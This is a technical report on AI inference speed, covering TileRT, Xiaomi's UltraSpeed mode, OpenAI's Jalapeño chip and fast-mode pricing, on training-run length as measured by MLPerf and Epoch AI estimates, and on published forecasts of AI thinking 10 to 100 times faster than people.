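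The table shows the fastest per-user speeds for GLM-5.1 in InferenceX, in tokens per second.

| System | Precision | 8,000-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TileRT on eight B200s | 8 bits | 340 | 494 |
| Best conventional software, 4 bits | 4 bits | 181 | 256 |
| Best conventional software, 8 bits | 8 bits | 114 | 136 |

The 181 tokens per second came from a GB300 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 newer Blackwell GPUs, using multi-token prediction. TileRT was 1.9 times as fast on a single eight-GPU server with weights twice as large, but it still reached only about 22% of the bandwidth ceiling.

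TileRT serves one request per server at a time. With 12 users, the GB300 system gave each of them 154 tokens per second and processed 240 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 160 for TileRT. These per-GPU figures must include prompt tokens, since TileRT's output of 340 tokens per second across eight GPUs is only about 43 each. TileRT therefore generated output 2.2 times as fast while processing a third fewer tokens per GPU. That is a much milder tradeoff than thirtyfold for tenfold, but the GB300 system was already running near the fast end of its range. Shan and colleagues estimate that TileRT is up to twice as fast as conventional software at equal cost per output token.

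A separate set of GPUs runs prefill with vLLM and copies the KV cache to the TileRT server. Shan and colleagues think the method's main commercial attraction is that a provider can send only its premium requests to TileRT and return TileRT's GPUs to ordinary work when demand for fast answers falls. A company that buys special chips has to guess in advance what share of its hardware to devote to fast answers.

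The software has to be rebuilt for each model, though. In August, the public version of TileRT supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and changing a model's attention mechanism can invalidate much of the schedule. Software also can't raise the limit set by memory bandwidth. Eight B200s need at least 1.1 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, which limits them to about 910 passes per second, so SRAM machines keep their advantage on large dense models.

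Kog claims 3,000 tokens per second for a single request on standard data-centre GPUs, but for a coding model with only two billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 4 GB. Kog estimates that eight H200s can read about 30.7 TB per second in practice, which would allow about 7,700 tokens per second. The claim is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence of how fast the same GPUs could run models hundreds of times larger.

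### Xiaomi's UltraSpeed mode

In June 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi offered a fast version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, its trillion-weight model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) claims more than 1,000 tokens per second on one standard server with eight GPUs, and up to about 1,200 in a demonstration.

Xiaomi combined TileRT with two changes to the model. It reduced the experts, which hold most of the weights, to 4 bits and left the rest at its original precision. To limit the loss of quality, it continued training the model with the rounding in place, and reports benchmark results close to the original's. It also added DFlash with blocks of eight tokens. On average, the large model accepted 6.3 tokens per block for coding, 5.6 for mathematics and 4.3 for agent tasks. By the formula above, excluding the large model's own token, these averages correspond to about 95% acceptance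 per token for coding and 86% for agent tasks. Xiaomi says acceptance is still low in general conversation.

So the speed depends a lot on the text. If the 1,200 tokens per second came from coding, the large model was making about 190 passes per second. At that rate, it would produce around 820 tokens per second on agent tasks, and 380 in a conversation where each pass yielded only two tokens.

Xiaomi's 1,200 tokens per second and TileRT's 340 come from the same software but very different tests. InferenceX ran GLM-5.1 at 8 bits with fixed prompt and answer lengths. Xiaomi ran a different model with 4-bit experts and a draft method tuned for it, measured the speed itself, and reported the best result. Cerebras's 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, also a trillion-weight model, came from an independent test with 10,000-token prompts, so Xiaomi's higher figure doesn't show that eight GPUs are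 faster than Cerebras's wafers. Xiaomi's trial ran from 9 to 23 June for customers whose applications it approved. Xiaomi has since listed the commercial release as "coming soon".

### Jalapeño's memory and network

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom and unveiled it in June 2026. It published the first results on 25 August, when its engineers presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference.

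Each Jalapeño chip performs 13.4 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and reads 15.4 TB per second from 216 GiB of HBM4, according to ServeTheHome, or about 435 operations for each weight it reads. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give a rating of 17.5 petaflops for each of the two processor chips in Nvidia's Rubin, which works out to about 800 operations per weight. (The figure of 570 given earlier is based on a lower rating of 25 petaflops for the whole GPU.) Groq's LP30 performs about 8. Like a GPU, Jalapeño therefore needs a large batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, in its case more than 200 users, and any advantage at small batches has to come from less waiting.

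At Hot Chips, OpenAI's engineers calculated that the combined bandwidth of 128 chips would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user without speculative decoding, but said the real system falls well short. They attributed the gap to long paths to memory, cores competing for the same memory, and barriers. Shan and colleagues describe how the design addresses these delays.

On a GPU, data may have to travel a long shared path from memory to a core. Jalapeño divides its cores and its HBM into slices and gives each slice of cores a short path to its own slice of memory. Engineers place the weights and the KV cache so that cores mostly read from nearby memory. A dedicated network on the chip adds up partial results, and a slower general network carries everything else.

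The cores also have caches, fetch data ahead of time and can reorder their instructions, so one late piece of data need not hold up everything behind it. Groq left out caches and reordering to make timing exact. OpenAI's design avoids many barriers, but its timing is harder to predict and it depends on fetching the right data early enough. OpenAI's engineers leave much of the tuning this requires to the company's own AI models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code for selected blocks of gpt-oss ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the versions human experts wrote.

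A rack holds 128 chips. Switches connect every chip in a rack to every other, at up to 600 GB per second per chip. A slower network, at 200 GB per second per chip, joins up to 16 racks, or 2,048 chips. Operators can use the fast network for tensor parallelism and the slower one to spread a model's experts across racks.

OpenAI runs prefill, drafting and decode on the same chips, unlike systems that pair GPUs with Groq's or Cerebras's hardware. The KV cache doesn't have to move between machines, and the chip switches off circuits that the current phase doesn't need. Using one kind of chip also avoids the risk of splitting a data centre between two kinds of machine in the wrong proportion. Shan and colleagues expected separate prefill machines to help, as they do on GPUs, and still think separation can work better when demand is large and steady.

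### What OpenAI compared

OpenAI tested three open models in InferenceX, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Its published results compare Jalapeño with two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell, the GB200 and GB300. Neither side used speculative decoding. Each cell below lists Jalapeño's figure first, and the throughput figures appear to count prompt and answer tokens together.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens/s per kilowatt | Fastest per-user speed (tokens/s) | Shortest time for a whole request |
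|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1,459 and 535 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 700 and 169 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 694 and 182 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput depends on measuring it per watt. OpenAI divided by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by those ratings gives throughput per chip, which on DeepSeek R1 is about 13,700 tokens per second for Jalapeño and 16,500 for the GB300. Measuring per watt makes sense for OpenAI because electricity limits how much it can install, but a buyer short of chips rather than power would rank the chips differently.

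Chip power ratings also leave out the rest of the machine. Shan and colleagues estimate that a rack of 128 chips and the rack of host computers beside it draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Jalapeño still outperformed Blackwell in their charts, which include all the electricity a system draws.

OpenAI also advertises 54 to 104 times the throughput at the previous best per-user speed. These ratios are large mainly because they compare the chips at the speed where the GPU's throughput is lowest. At 169 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek R1, the GB300 processes 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 1% of its peak. Jalapeño processes 12,258 at the same speed, or 62% of its own peak. Jalapeño also loses throughput as per-user speed rises, but far more slowly. It loses 63% of its peak at the GB300's best speed on Kimi K2.5, and 73% at the GB200's best speed on gpt-oss-120b.

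Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 shrinks to about 1.5 times the peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times lower response time when the GB300 uses multi-token prediction and Jalapeño still uses no speculative decoding. The GPUs in OpenAI's comparison also ran conventional software, and TileRT's results show that better software can nearly double a GPU system's best speed. TileRT didn't support any of these three models in August, so no direct test of Jalapeño against GPUs running TileRT exists.

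Rubin is a fairer comparison for Jalapeño than Blackwell is, because Rubin and Jalapeño both use HBM4. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with the results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt and about as many per dollar, although Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. Shan and colleagues expect speculative decoding to cut Jalapeño's cost per token by a factor of three to five. Both systems were at an early stage, and later software could change which one performs better.

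### What is missing and when it enters service

OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño figures. SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip answered a set of school mathematics problems about as accurately as Nvidia's chips, but they didn't run the full benchmark suite themselves.

They had also seen no results on AgentX, their test of coding agents, where the median prompt has 140,000 tokens and each conversation runs over many turns. Such work depends on storing and reusing very large KV caches, which a single 8,000-token prompt hardly tests. OpenAI says that Jalapeño's lead grows on the company's own largest models and that they take less than a millisecond per token, but it gives no detailed results. The three models with published results are also older than the newest open models.

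OpenAI planned to begin installing the chip by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually through 2027, with most of the chips arriving late that year. A revised version, already in manufacturing in August, should deliver about 25% more performance per watt. On 1 December, Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a leased data centre. Reuters could not verify the report. At 160 kilowatts per pair of racks, 300 megawatts would supply about 240,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

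### What customers pay for fast modes

Leading laboratories already sell faster versions of their models. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, for input and then output.

| Model | Standard | Fast | Price ratio | Advertised speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch of its fast mode | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 6 | 2.5× |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | 2 | up to 2.5× |
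| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | 2 | up to 2.5× |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 | 2 | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed, June trial | – | – | 3 | about 10× |

The Opus 4.6 prices are for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The standard price of Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the fast price of GPT-6 Astra comes from *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a page by the reseller Vercel. Anthropic also offers fast modes for Opus 5.5 at $8 and $40 and for Opus 5 at $10 and $50.

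Anthropic's fast mode price has thus fallen from six times the standard price to twice that price, for the same advertised speedup. Anthropic says that fast mode runs the same model in a configuration that favours speed over cost. The price doesn't show what fast mode costs to run, since a provider may accept a smaller margin or run its standard service faster than the cheapest setting.

For the request priced in the discussion of Cerebras, with 10,000 tokens to read and 5,000 to write, GPT-5.6 Sol's Fast mode costs 14 cents more than Standard and saves about 56 seconds at the top advertised speed. That is roughly $9 per hour saved, compared with an estimated $29 for Ultrafast.

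The first time a Claude user turns on fast mode in a conversation, Anthropic charges the full fast input price for the entire conversation so far, because the two modes keep separate caches. With 200,000 tokens of history on Fable 5.2, that costs $3.20, compared with 4 cents to read the same text from the standard cache. Anthropic therefore advises users to turn fast mode on at the start of a session and to leave it off for long unsupervised jobs.

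## What faster chips do to the length of training runs

Training takes weeks or months, and faster chips could either shorten the run or let developers train a larger model in the same time. In benchmark results from November 2026, Nvidia's Rubin GPUs finished a fixed training job in half the time their predecessors took. Even so, training runs for the largest models have grown longer every year. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, also limits how much faster chips can shorten training, because the model has to write long attempts before it can learn from them.

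### One training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. A batch is the text that goes into one step, often millions of tokens.

1. In the forward pass, the GPUs measure the model's error on the batch.
2. In the backward pass, they calculate the gradient, a list with one number per weight for how a small change in that weight would have altered the error.
3. Each group of GPUs holds its own copy of the model and has seen only its share of the batch, so the groups average their gradients in an all-reduce.
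4. Every group then changes its weights by the same small amount, which keeps the copies identical.

Suppose one group calculates a gradient of 0.3 for some weight and another calculates 0.1. The average is 0.2, so with a step size of 0.01, both groups lower that weight by 0.002.

Training splits over many chips much better than decode does. The text already exists, so the GPUs can process all its positions in parallel, as in prefill. Patel and Singh estimate that training takes six operations per weight per token, which is 420 billion per token for Llama 3 70B. If an H100 handled 8,192 tokens at once, the arithmetic would take at least 3.5 seconds, while reading the weights once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass would take 0.08 seconds. In decode for a single user, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic.

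Communication is also easier in training than in decode. Decode needs hundreds of small exchanges per token, while the groups of chips in training exchange one message per step, 140 GB for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, so a few microseconds of delay hardly matter. Chips can also do some of the exchange while they compute. Erdil's formula gave 26 as the best number of H100s for fast decode of this model, but training can use thousands.

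The steps themselves have to run one after another, because each gradient is valid only for the weights at which the GPUs calculated it. Patel and Singh assume 15 trillion tokens of text in their estimate for Llama 3 70B. With 16 million tokens per batch, that makes about 940,000 steps. The length of a run is therefore the number of steps multiplied by the time per step.

### The critical batch size

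With more chips, a developer can divide the same batch into smaller shares, which shortens each step until communication between chips takes up most of the time. The developer can also give each chip as much text as before, which makes the batch larger and keeps each step the same length. This saves time only if the model then needs fewer steps.

Larger batches improve each training step at first. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and averaging over four times as much text halves the noise. Opinion polls work the same way. Going from 100 to 1,000 respondents cuts the margin of error from about 10 points to 3, but going from 100,000 to a million only cuts it from 0.3 to 0.1, which changes no conclusion. Once the gradient is accurate enough, a better estimate barely improves the step.

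Sam McCandlish and co-authors at OpenAI described this limit in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Their approximate rule is

number of steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch).

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical model that needs at least 10,000 steps and has a critical batch size of one million tokens, assuming that the number of chips grows with the batch and every step takes one second.

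| Batch (tokens) | Relative number of chips | Steps | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 110,000 | 11 billion | 31 hours |
| 1 million | 10 | 20,000 | 20 billion | 5.6 hours |
| 4 million | 40 | 12,500 | 50 billion | 3.5 hours |
| 10 million | 100 | 11,000 | 110 billion | 3.1 hours |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes training 5.5 times faster. The second makes it only 1.8 times faster and uses more than five times as much computing.

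McCandlish and his co-authors found critical batches ranging from tens of thousands of images for a picture-recognition task to millions of game observations for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The critical batch also grows during a run. Early on, almost any text moves the weights in roughly the right direction, but later improvements are subtler and require averaging over more text. A developer can therefore use more chips efficiently near the end of a long run than at its start.

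### MLPerf's training times

The best public evidence on training speed comes from MLPerf, a set of tests managed by the industry consortium MLCommons. *MLPerf Training* measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, so processing text quickly doesn't improve a machine's result unless the text improves the model. Companies run the tests on their own machines, and MLCommons publishes the results after peer review.

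The largest language model in the November 2026 round, version 6.1, is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights. The times below are from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the time, which shows how much computing each result used.

| Chip | Number of chips | Time to train (minutes) | Chip-hours |
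|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 209 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 69 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 2,048 | 5.03 | 172 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 4,096 | 2.62 | 179 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 |

Scaling efficiency is the speedup divided by the increase in the number of chips. Four times as many Rubin GPUs trained the model 3.9 times as fast, an efficiency of 97%. GB300s did about as well between 256 and 1,024 GPUs, although Google Cloud submitted the 256-GPU result and Nvidia the 1,024-GPU one. From 1,024 to 10,240 GB300s, efficiency fell to 58%, with ten times as many chips training the model 5.8 times as fast. Google's TPUs kept 96% efficiency up to 4,096 chips, but doubling that number made training only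 1.54 times as fast, an efficiency of 77%.

The times alone don't show whether slower communication or oversized batches caused the losses, but results for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, point towards batches. Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster*, a summary of a Microsoft post, reports that a step took about 1.27 seconds on 7,168 GPUs and practically the same at another cluster size. If steps don't get shorter as the cluster grows, all the time saved must come from needing fewer of them. Microsoft finished the test in just over seven minutes on 8,192 GPUs, enough time for about 330 steps. Nvidia needed 10 minutes for the same model on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs in 2025, so 1.6 times as many GPUs made training 1.41 times as fast, an efficiency of 88%. Software probably improved between the two rounds, in which case the true efficiency was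 lower.

### Newer chips, more chips, better software

The DeepSeek-V3 results show how much of the speedup came from newer chips and how much from using more of them. Going from 256 GB300s to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the time from 31.96 to 4.14 minutes, a factor of 7.7. Quadrupling the number of GB300s made the run 3.98 times as fast, and replacing them with the same number of Rubin GPUs made it another 1.94 times as fast.

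The factor of nearly two is Rubin's best result. Nvidia (2026) lists speedups per GPU of 1.5 to 1.6 for two Llama models, an image generator and gpt-oss-20b, a small mixture of experts. The speedup for a recommendation system was 1.4. Most of these are close to the 60% rise in 16-bit arithmetic from Blackwell to Rubin, as one would expect if arithmetic limits training. DeepSeek-V3 gained more, possibly because training a large mixture of experts requires chips to exchange a lot of data, and Rubin's connections are faster. Results also vary between operators with the same chips. For example, CoreWeave needed 17.65 minutes on 256 Rubin GPUs, 9% longer than Nvidia.

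Software improvements shortened training runs considerably within a few months. In the June round, Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. In November, the same number of GB300s took 1.53 minutes, which is 1.3 times as fast. Hardwareluxx reports that software alone raised Nvidia's speed by 20–85% between the rounds, depending on the model, and AMD's by about 20%. It attributes part of the gains to coding agents that monitor the training and adapt its software. Comparing a new chip with an older one that runs old software would therefore overstate the new chip's advantage.

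None of these tests trains a finished model. MLCommons (2026) describes its gpt-oss-20b test as a "representative sliver" of end-to-end training, chosen to keep the cost down, and the largest tests finish too quickly to cover a full run. A 90-day run lasts about 94,000 times as long as the 1.38-minute record. A short test of early training probably also reaches its critical batch at a smaller cluster than a full run would, so the loss of efficiency above 4,096 chips may exaggerate the problem for developers. The test clusters are also small by industry standards. Hardwareluxx puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 550,000 GPUs, more than 50 times as many as the largest entry.

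### Frontier runs have become longer

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), which makes runs almost four times as long after four years. The estimate covers 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they appeared and whose training time is known or can be estimated. Runs would have become much shorter if developers had used faster chips only to save time, since a data-centre GPU of 2024 performs eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as one of 2020.

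Other estimates also show training runs getting longer, but more slowly. Epoch AI finds that training time for notable models of all kinds has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. In a comment in *empirical evidence against the longest training run*, Epoch estimates growth of around 30% a year over the past decade and says that recent large runs often take up to 90 days, citing Llama 3.

Training runs can take longer on faster chips if developers train on much more data. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but according to Patel and Singh, the first took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train and the second about 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 7.5 times as many, because Meta used 15 trillion tokens instead of two trillion. On 16,000 GPUs that sustain 40% of their 16-bit peak, training Llama 2 70B would take 4.9 days with A100s and 1.5 days with H100s. Llama 3 70B would take 11.5 days with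 H100s, more than twice as long as Llama 2 70B with A100s, even though the H100s are about three times as fast.

Faster hardware has made frontier runs larger rather than shorter. It does shorten jobs of a fixed size, which helps companies that retrain small models often and researchers who want to test an idea the same day. Better use of the chips contributed little to the growth of the largest runs. Across the 22 models for which Epoch AI has figures, the share of peak speed that developers achieved rose by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

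### How long a run can sensibly last

Runs can't keep lengthening at this rate, because a developer who commits to a long run misses the improvements that arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. Together, these increase the effective computing power a dollar buys about fourfold each year.

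Suppose a laboratory needs a model in 24 months and cannot change its chips or methods once the training run starts. It can start now with today's technology, or wait and train for a shorter time with better technology. The last column shows how many months the same training would take with today's technology.

| Start after | Length of run | Speed, compared with starting now | Training achieved |
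|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 24 months | 1.0 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4.1 | 49 |
| 15.4 months | 8.6 months | 6.0 | 52 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 8.2 | 49 |
| 21 months | 3 months | 11.6 | 35 |

The best length for a training run, in years, is 1 ÷ ln(g), where g is the yearly improvement factor. If g is 4.05, the best length is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Any length between six months and a year achieves at least 93% of the maximum, but a two-year run achieves less than half.

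Algorithms matter far more than chips in this calculation. If only hardware improved, the best run length would be more than three years. If hardware price-performance doubled every year instead of growing 1.35-fold, the best run length would fall only from 8.6 to 6.7 months. The argument also assumes smooth progress. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main estimate.

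At the current rate of growth, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of one year and projects that runs will reach it around 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, that growth will slow unless developers buy chips faster or spread one run over several data centres.

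Several sites can work on one training run because the groups of chips at different sites exchange gradients only once per step. A signal takes about five milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, which hardly matters when a step takes several seconds. Sending a gradient of hundreds of gigabytes that far is harder. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

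### Reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to write

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which the model learns from text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material by writing several attempts at a problem, such as a programming task. A program scores the attempts, for example by running tests on the code, and a training step makes the choices in the successful ones more likely. The next round needs new attempts from the improved model.

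Learning from an attempt can be spread across many chips as well as pretraining can, but the attempt itself has to be generated one token at a time. Suppose the longest attempt in a round has 20,000 tokens, the GPUs generate 50 tokens per second per attempt, and the learning step takes 40 seconds. Generation then takes 400 seconds, or 91% of the round. Making the learning step ten times as fast would shorten the round from 440 seconds to 404, while making generation ten times as fast would shorten it to 80. Over a thousand rounds, faster generation would cut the total time from about five days to less than one.

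More chips can write more attempts at once, but an attempt can't finish faster than the per-user speed allows. Operators can raise that speed by lowering throughput, as they do for paying customers, a tradeoff that has no equivalent in pretraining. A 20,000-token attempt would take 13 minutes at 25 tokens per second and 77 seconds at 260, the two settings that SemiAnalysis measured, but the faster setting would require about 30 times as many GPUs to write the same number of attempts at once.

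The November round of MLPerf was the first to include a test of this kind, in which Qwen3.5 practises programming tasks. The table compares it with the DeepSeek-V3 test on the same two systems, CoreWeave's 256 older Blackwell GPUs (GB200s) and Nvidia's 1,024 Rubin GPUs. The first DeepSeek-V3 time is calculated from CoreWeave's statement that its Rubin system was 2.7 times as fast.

| Test | 256 GB200s (minutes) | 1,024 Rubin GPUs (minutes) | Speedup |
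|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | about 48 | 4.14 | about 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5, reinforcement learning | 22.78 | 10.44 | 2.2 |

Using four times as many GPUs, all of them newer, made pretraining more than eleven times as fast but reinforcement learning little more than twice as fast. Hardwareluxx also notes reinforcement learning's weaker scaling on both the GB300 and Rubin, and suspects that the task itself, rather than the hardware, limits parallelisation or communication. A long attempt that additional chips can't shorten would produce this pattern, as would attempts that wait for their code to run. The total times are not enough to distinguish these causes.

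Rubin's gain per GPU was also smaller. In a comparison using 64 of each GPU, Rubin was 1.4 times as fast as the GB300, even though its memory bandwidth is 2.75 times as high. If reading weights from memory had been the bottleneck, the gain should have been larger. Time spent waiting for the chips to synchronise or for the tests to run may explain the difference.

Laboratories can avoid some of the delay by letting one set of chips write while another learns. Google did this on 640 Ironwood TPUs, which finished the Qwen3.5 test in 18.02 minutes, and reports that the learning chips waited less than 3% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much of the total computing went into writing. Attempts still under way when the weights change come from an outdated version of the model, and if that version is too old, the model learns from mistakes it no longer makes.

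Writing the attempts is the same work as answering customers, so the same software and hardware can do it. Nvidia's entries used the serving programs TensorRT-LLM and vLLM. Chips built for decode, such as Groq's or Cerebras's, could in principle write the attempts while GPUs update the weights. The decode chips would need a new copy of the weights whenever theirs became too outdated. A trillion weights at 8 bits take up a terabyte, which would take about seven seconds to send over a single Cerebras CS-3's connection and much less over the connections of all 23 wafers that hold such a model.

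## Forecasts of AI that thinks 10 to 100 times faster than people

In several well-known forecasts, advanced AI thinks many times faster than people, most often 10 to 100 times faster. Older versions of the claim compare a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of neurons. Newer ones compare how fast a model writes with how fast people read, type or think. By late 2026, companies were selling text generation at the speeds the newer forecasts assumed, in some cases years earlier than forecast. But converting writing speed into thinking speed also requires knowing how many tokens a model needs for work that takes a person an hour, and none of the forecasts includes a measurement of that number.

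### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His main example is a brain emulation, a program that imitates a particular brain in detail. An emulation running 10,000 times as fast as the original brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. One running a million times as fast could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

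Bostrom's hardware argument compares the speeds of neurons and electronic parts. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a processor ticks about two billion times per second, or ten million times as fast. He also noted that the brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps in any task it completes in under a second. He did not calculate how fast any particular program would run on electronic hardware.

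### Steinhardt's forward pass

In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated how fast language models could run. He told a reader that this speed matters because it would affect the pace of any research AI systems do.

He treated a model as a chain of matrix multiplications, usually two per layer, and cut each matrix into square blocks, one per GPU. If the blocks are too small, the GPU spends its time reading weights instead of calculating. The smallest block that keeps it fully busy takes

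time per multiplication = 54 × C² ÷ M³,

where C is the GPU's arithmetic speed in operations per second and M its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For Nvidia's A100, the blocks are about 470 numbers wide, the batch is about 470 requests, and the multiplication takes 0.7 microseconds. A slower network between machines raises this to 1.2. Steinhardt then allowed for GPUs that reach only 30–50% of their peak and for about 1.5 microseconds of latency, and settled on 4 to 5 microseconds.

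A model with 160 multiplications in sequence would need about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or roughly 1,400 tokens per second. Steinhardt compared this with a person, who takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word. The calculation requires 512 to 2,048 GPUs for one model and assumes that the links between GPUs in the same machine never cause delays.

The method also explains the earlier rule that doubling the cost per token can quadruple speed. If an operator halves both the width of the blocks and the batch, each GPU has an eighth as much arithmetic to do but a quarter as much data to read. Reading now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the step takes a quarter of the time and the GPU does arithmetic for only half of that, which doubles the cost per token. In general, lowering utilisation by a factor of *k* raises speed by *k*², until latency becomes the limit.

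### GPT-2030

Steinhardt used this rule in a 2023 essay, *What will GPT 2030 look like*, which predicts the properties of a typical large model in 2030. He considered several human speeds to compare it with. People speak at about 160 words per minute, read at 300 and can follow sped-up speech at about 400. One study put thinking at 380 words per minute if one counts the fragments people actually think in, and at about 4,200 if one expands the fragments into full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 words per minute because most of the numbers were close to it. That is 500 tokens per minute, or 8.3 per second.

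He then timed models as they counted up from 1. In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens per minute, almost exactly his figure for humans, and the smaller GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641. In a family of open models, a model *k* times larger was about *k*^0.6 times slower.

Steinhardt's median forecast was that AI would think five times faster than people in 2030, with a 50% chance that the figure would fall between 0.5 and 20 times human speed. After more than ten hours with data on model sizes and GPUs, he was still very unsure whether larger models would slow AI down more than better hardware would speed it up. He settled on five because he expected little practical benefit from going much faster. By his rule, operators could raise the speed another 25-fold, to 125 times human speed, by accepting a fivefold loss of throughput. That is about 1,040 tokens per second, close to the limit he had calculated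 for A100s.

The InferenceX measurements described earlier show a much worse tradeoff on real GPUs, largely because of fixed delays, which this rule mostly leaves out.

He also feared that new GPUs would make high speeds harder to reach, because their arithmetic was improving faster than their memory bandwidth. In his table, M³ ÷ C² fell from 87 million for the A100 to 7.2 million for the H100, although he used the H100's 8-bit arithmetic rate, which exaggerates the fall. Nvidia's Rubin has since reversed the decline, with a value of about 670 million based on its 16-bit rate and 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

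Steinhardt's forecast considers how many copies of a model could run at once as well as how fast each would think. GPT-3's training took as much computing as 900 billion forward passes, which at 500 tokens per minute is about 3,400 years of human thinking. Steinhardt expected the number of passes to grow with the amount of training data, and estimated that GPT-2030's developer could run copies at five times human speed and complete 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. He warned against picturing the model as a "sped-up human", since it would fail at some tasks that people find easy. He also noted that language models are wordier than people, so each of their words conveys less.

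### Amodei's 10 to 100 times

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of a model take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeats the range in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but adds that slow software or the physical world may hold the model back.

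Amodei explains in a footnote to the 2024 essay that the number is roughly the speed AI systems already had, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. He thought that larger models had slowed systems down about as much as better chips had sped them up, so he carried the existing speed forward.

At 500 words to a page, typing a page at 30 to 60 words per minute takes 8 to 17 minutes, so a model that writes one in 20 seconds is 25 to 50 times as fast as most people type. This is inside Amodei's range of 10 to 100. An average reader needs about two minutes per page, six times as long as the model, which is below that range. A page in 20 seconds is also only about 33 tokens per second, or four times Steinhardt's rate for human thought. Amodei compares the model with people's reading and writing, which is weak evidence of how long it takes to work something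 out.

He doesn't expect the rest of the world to speed up by the same factor. In biology, where experiments take time, he predicts about ten times the normal rate of progress.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its speed figures come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), which assumes that the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers.

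| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
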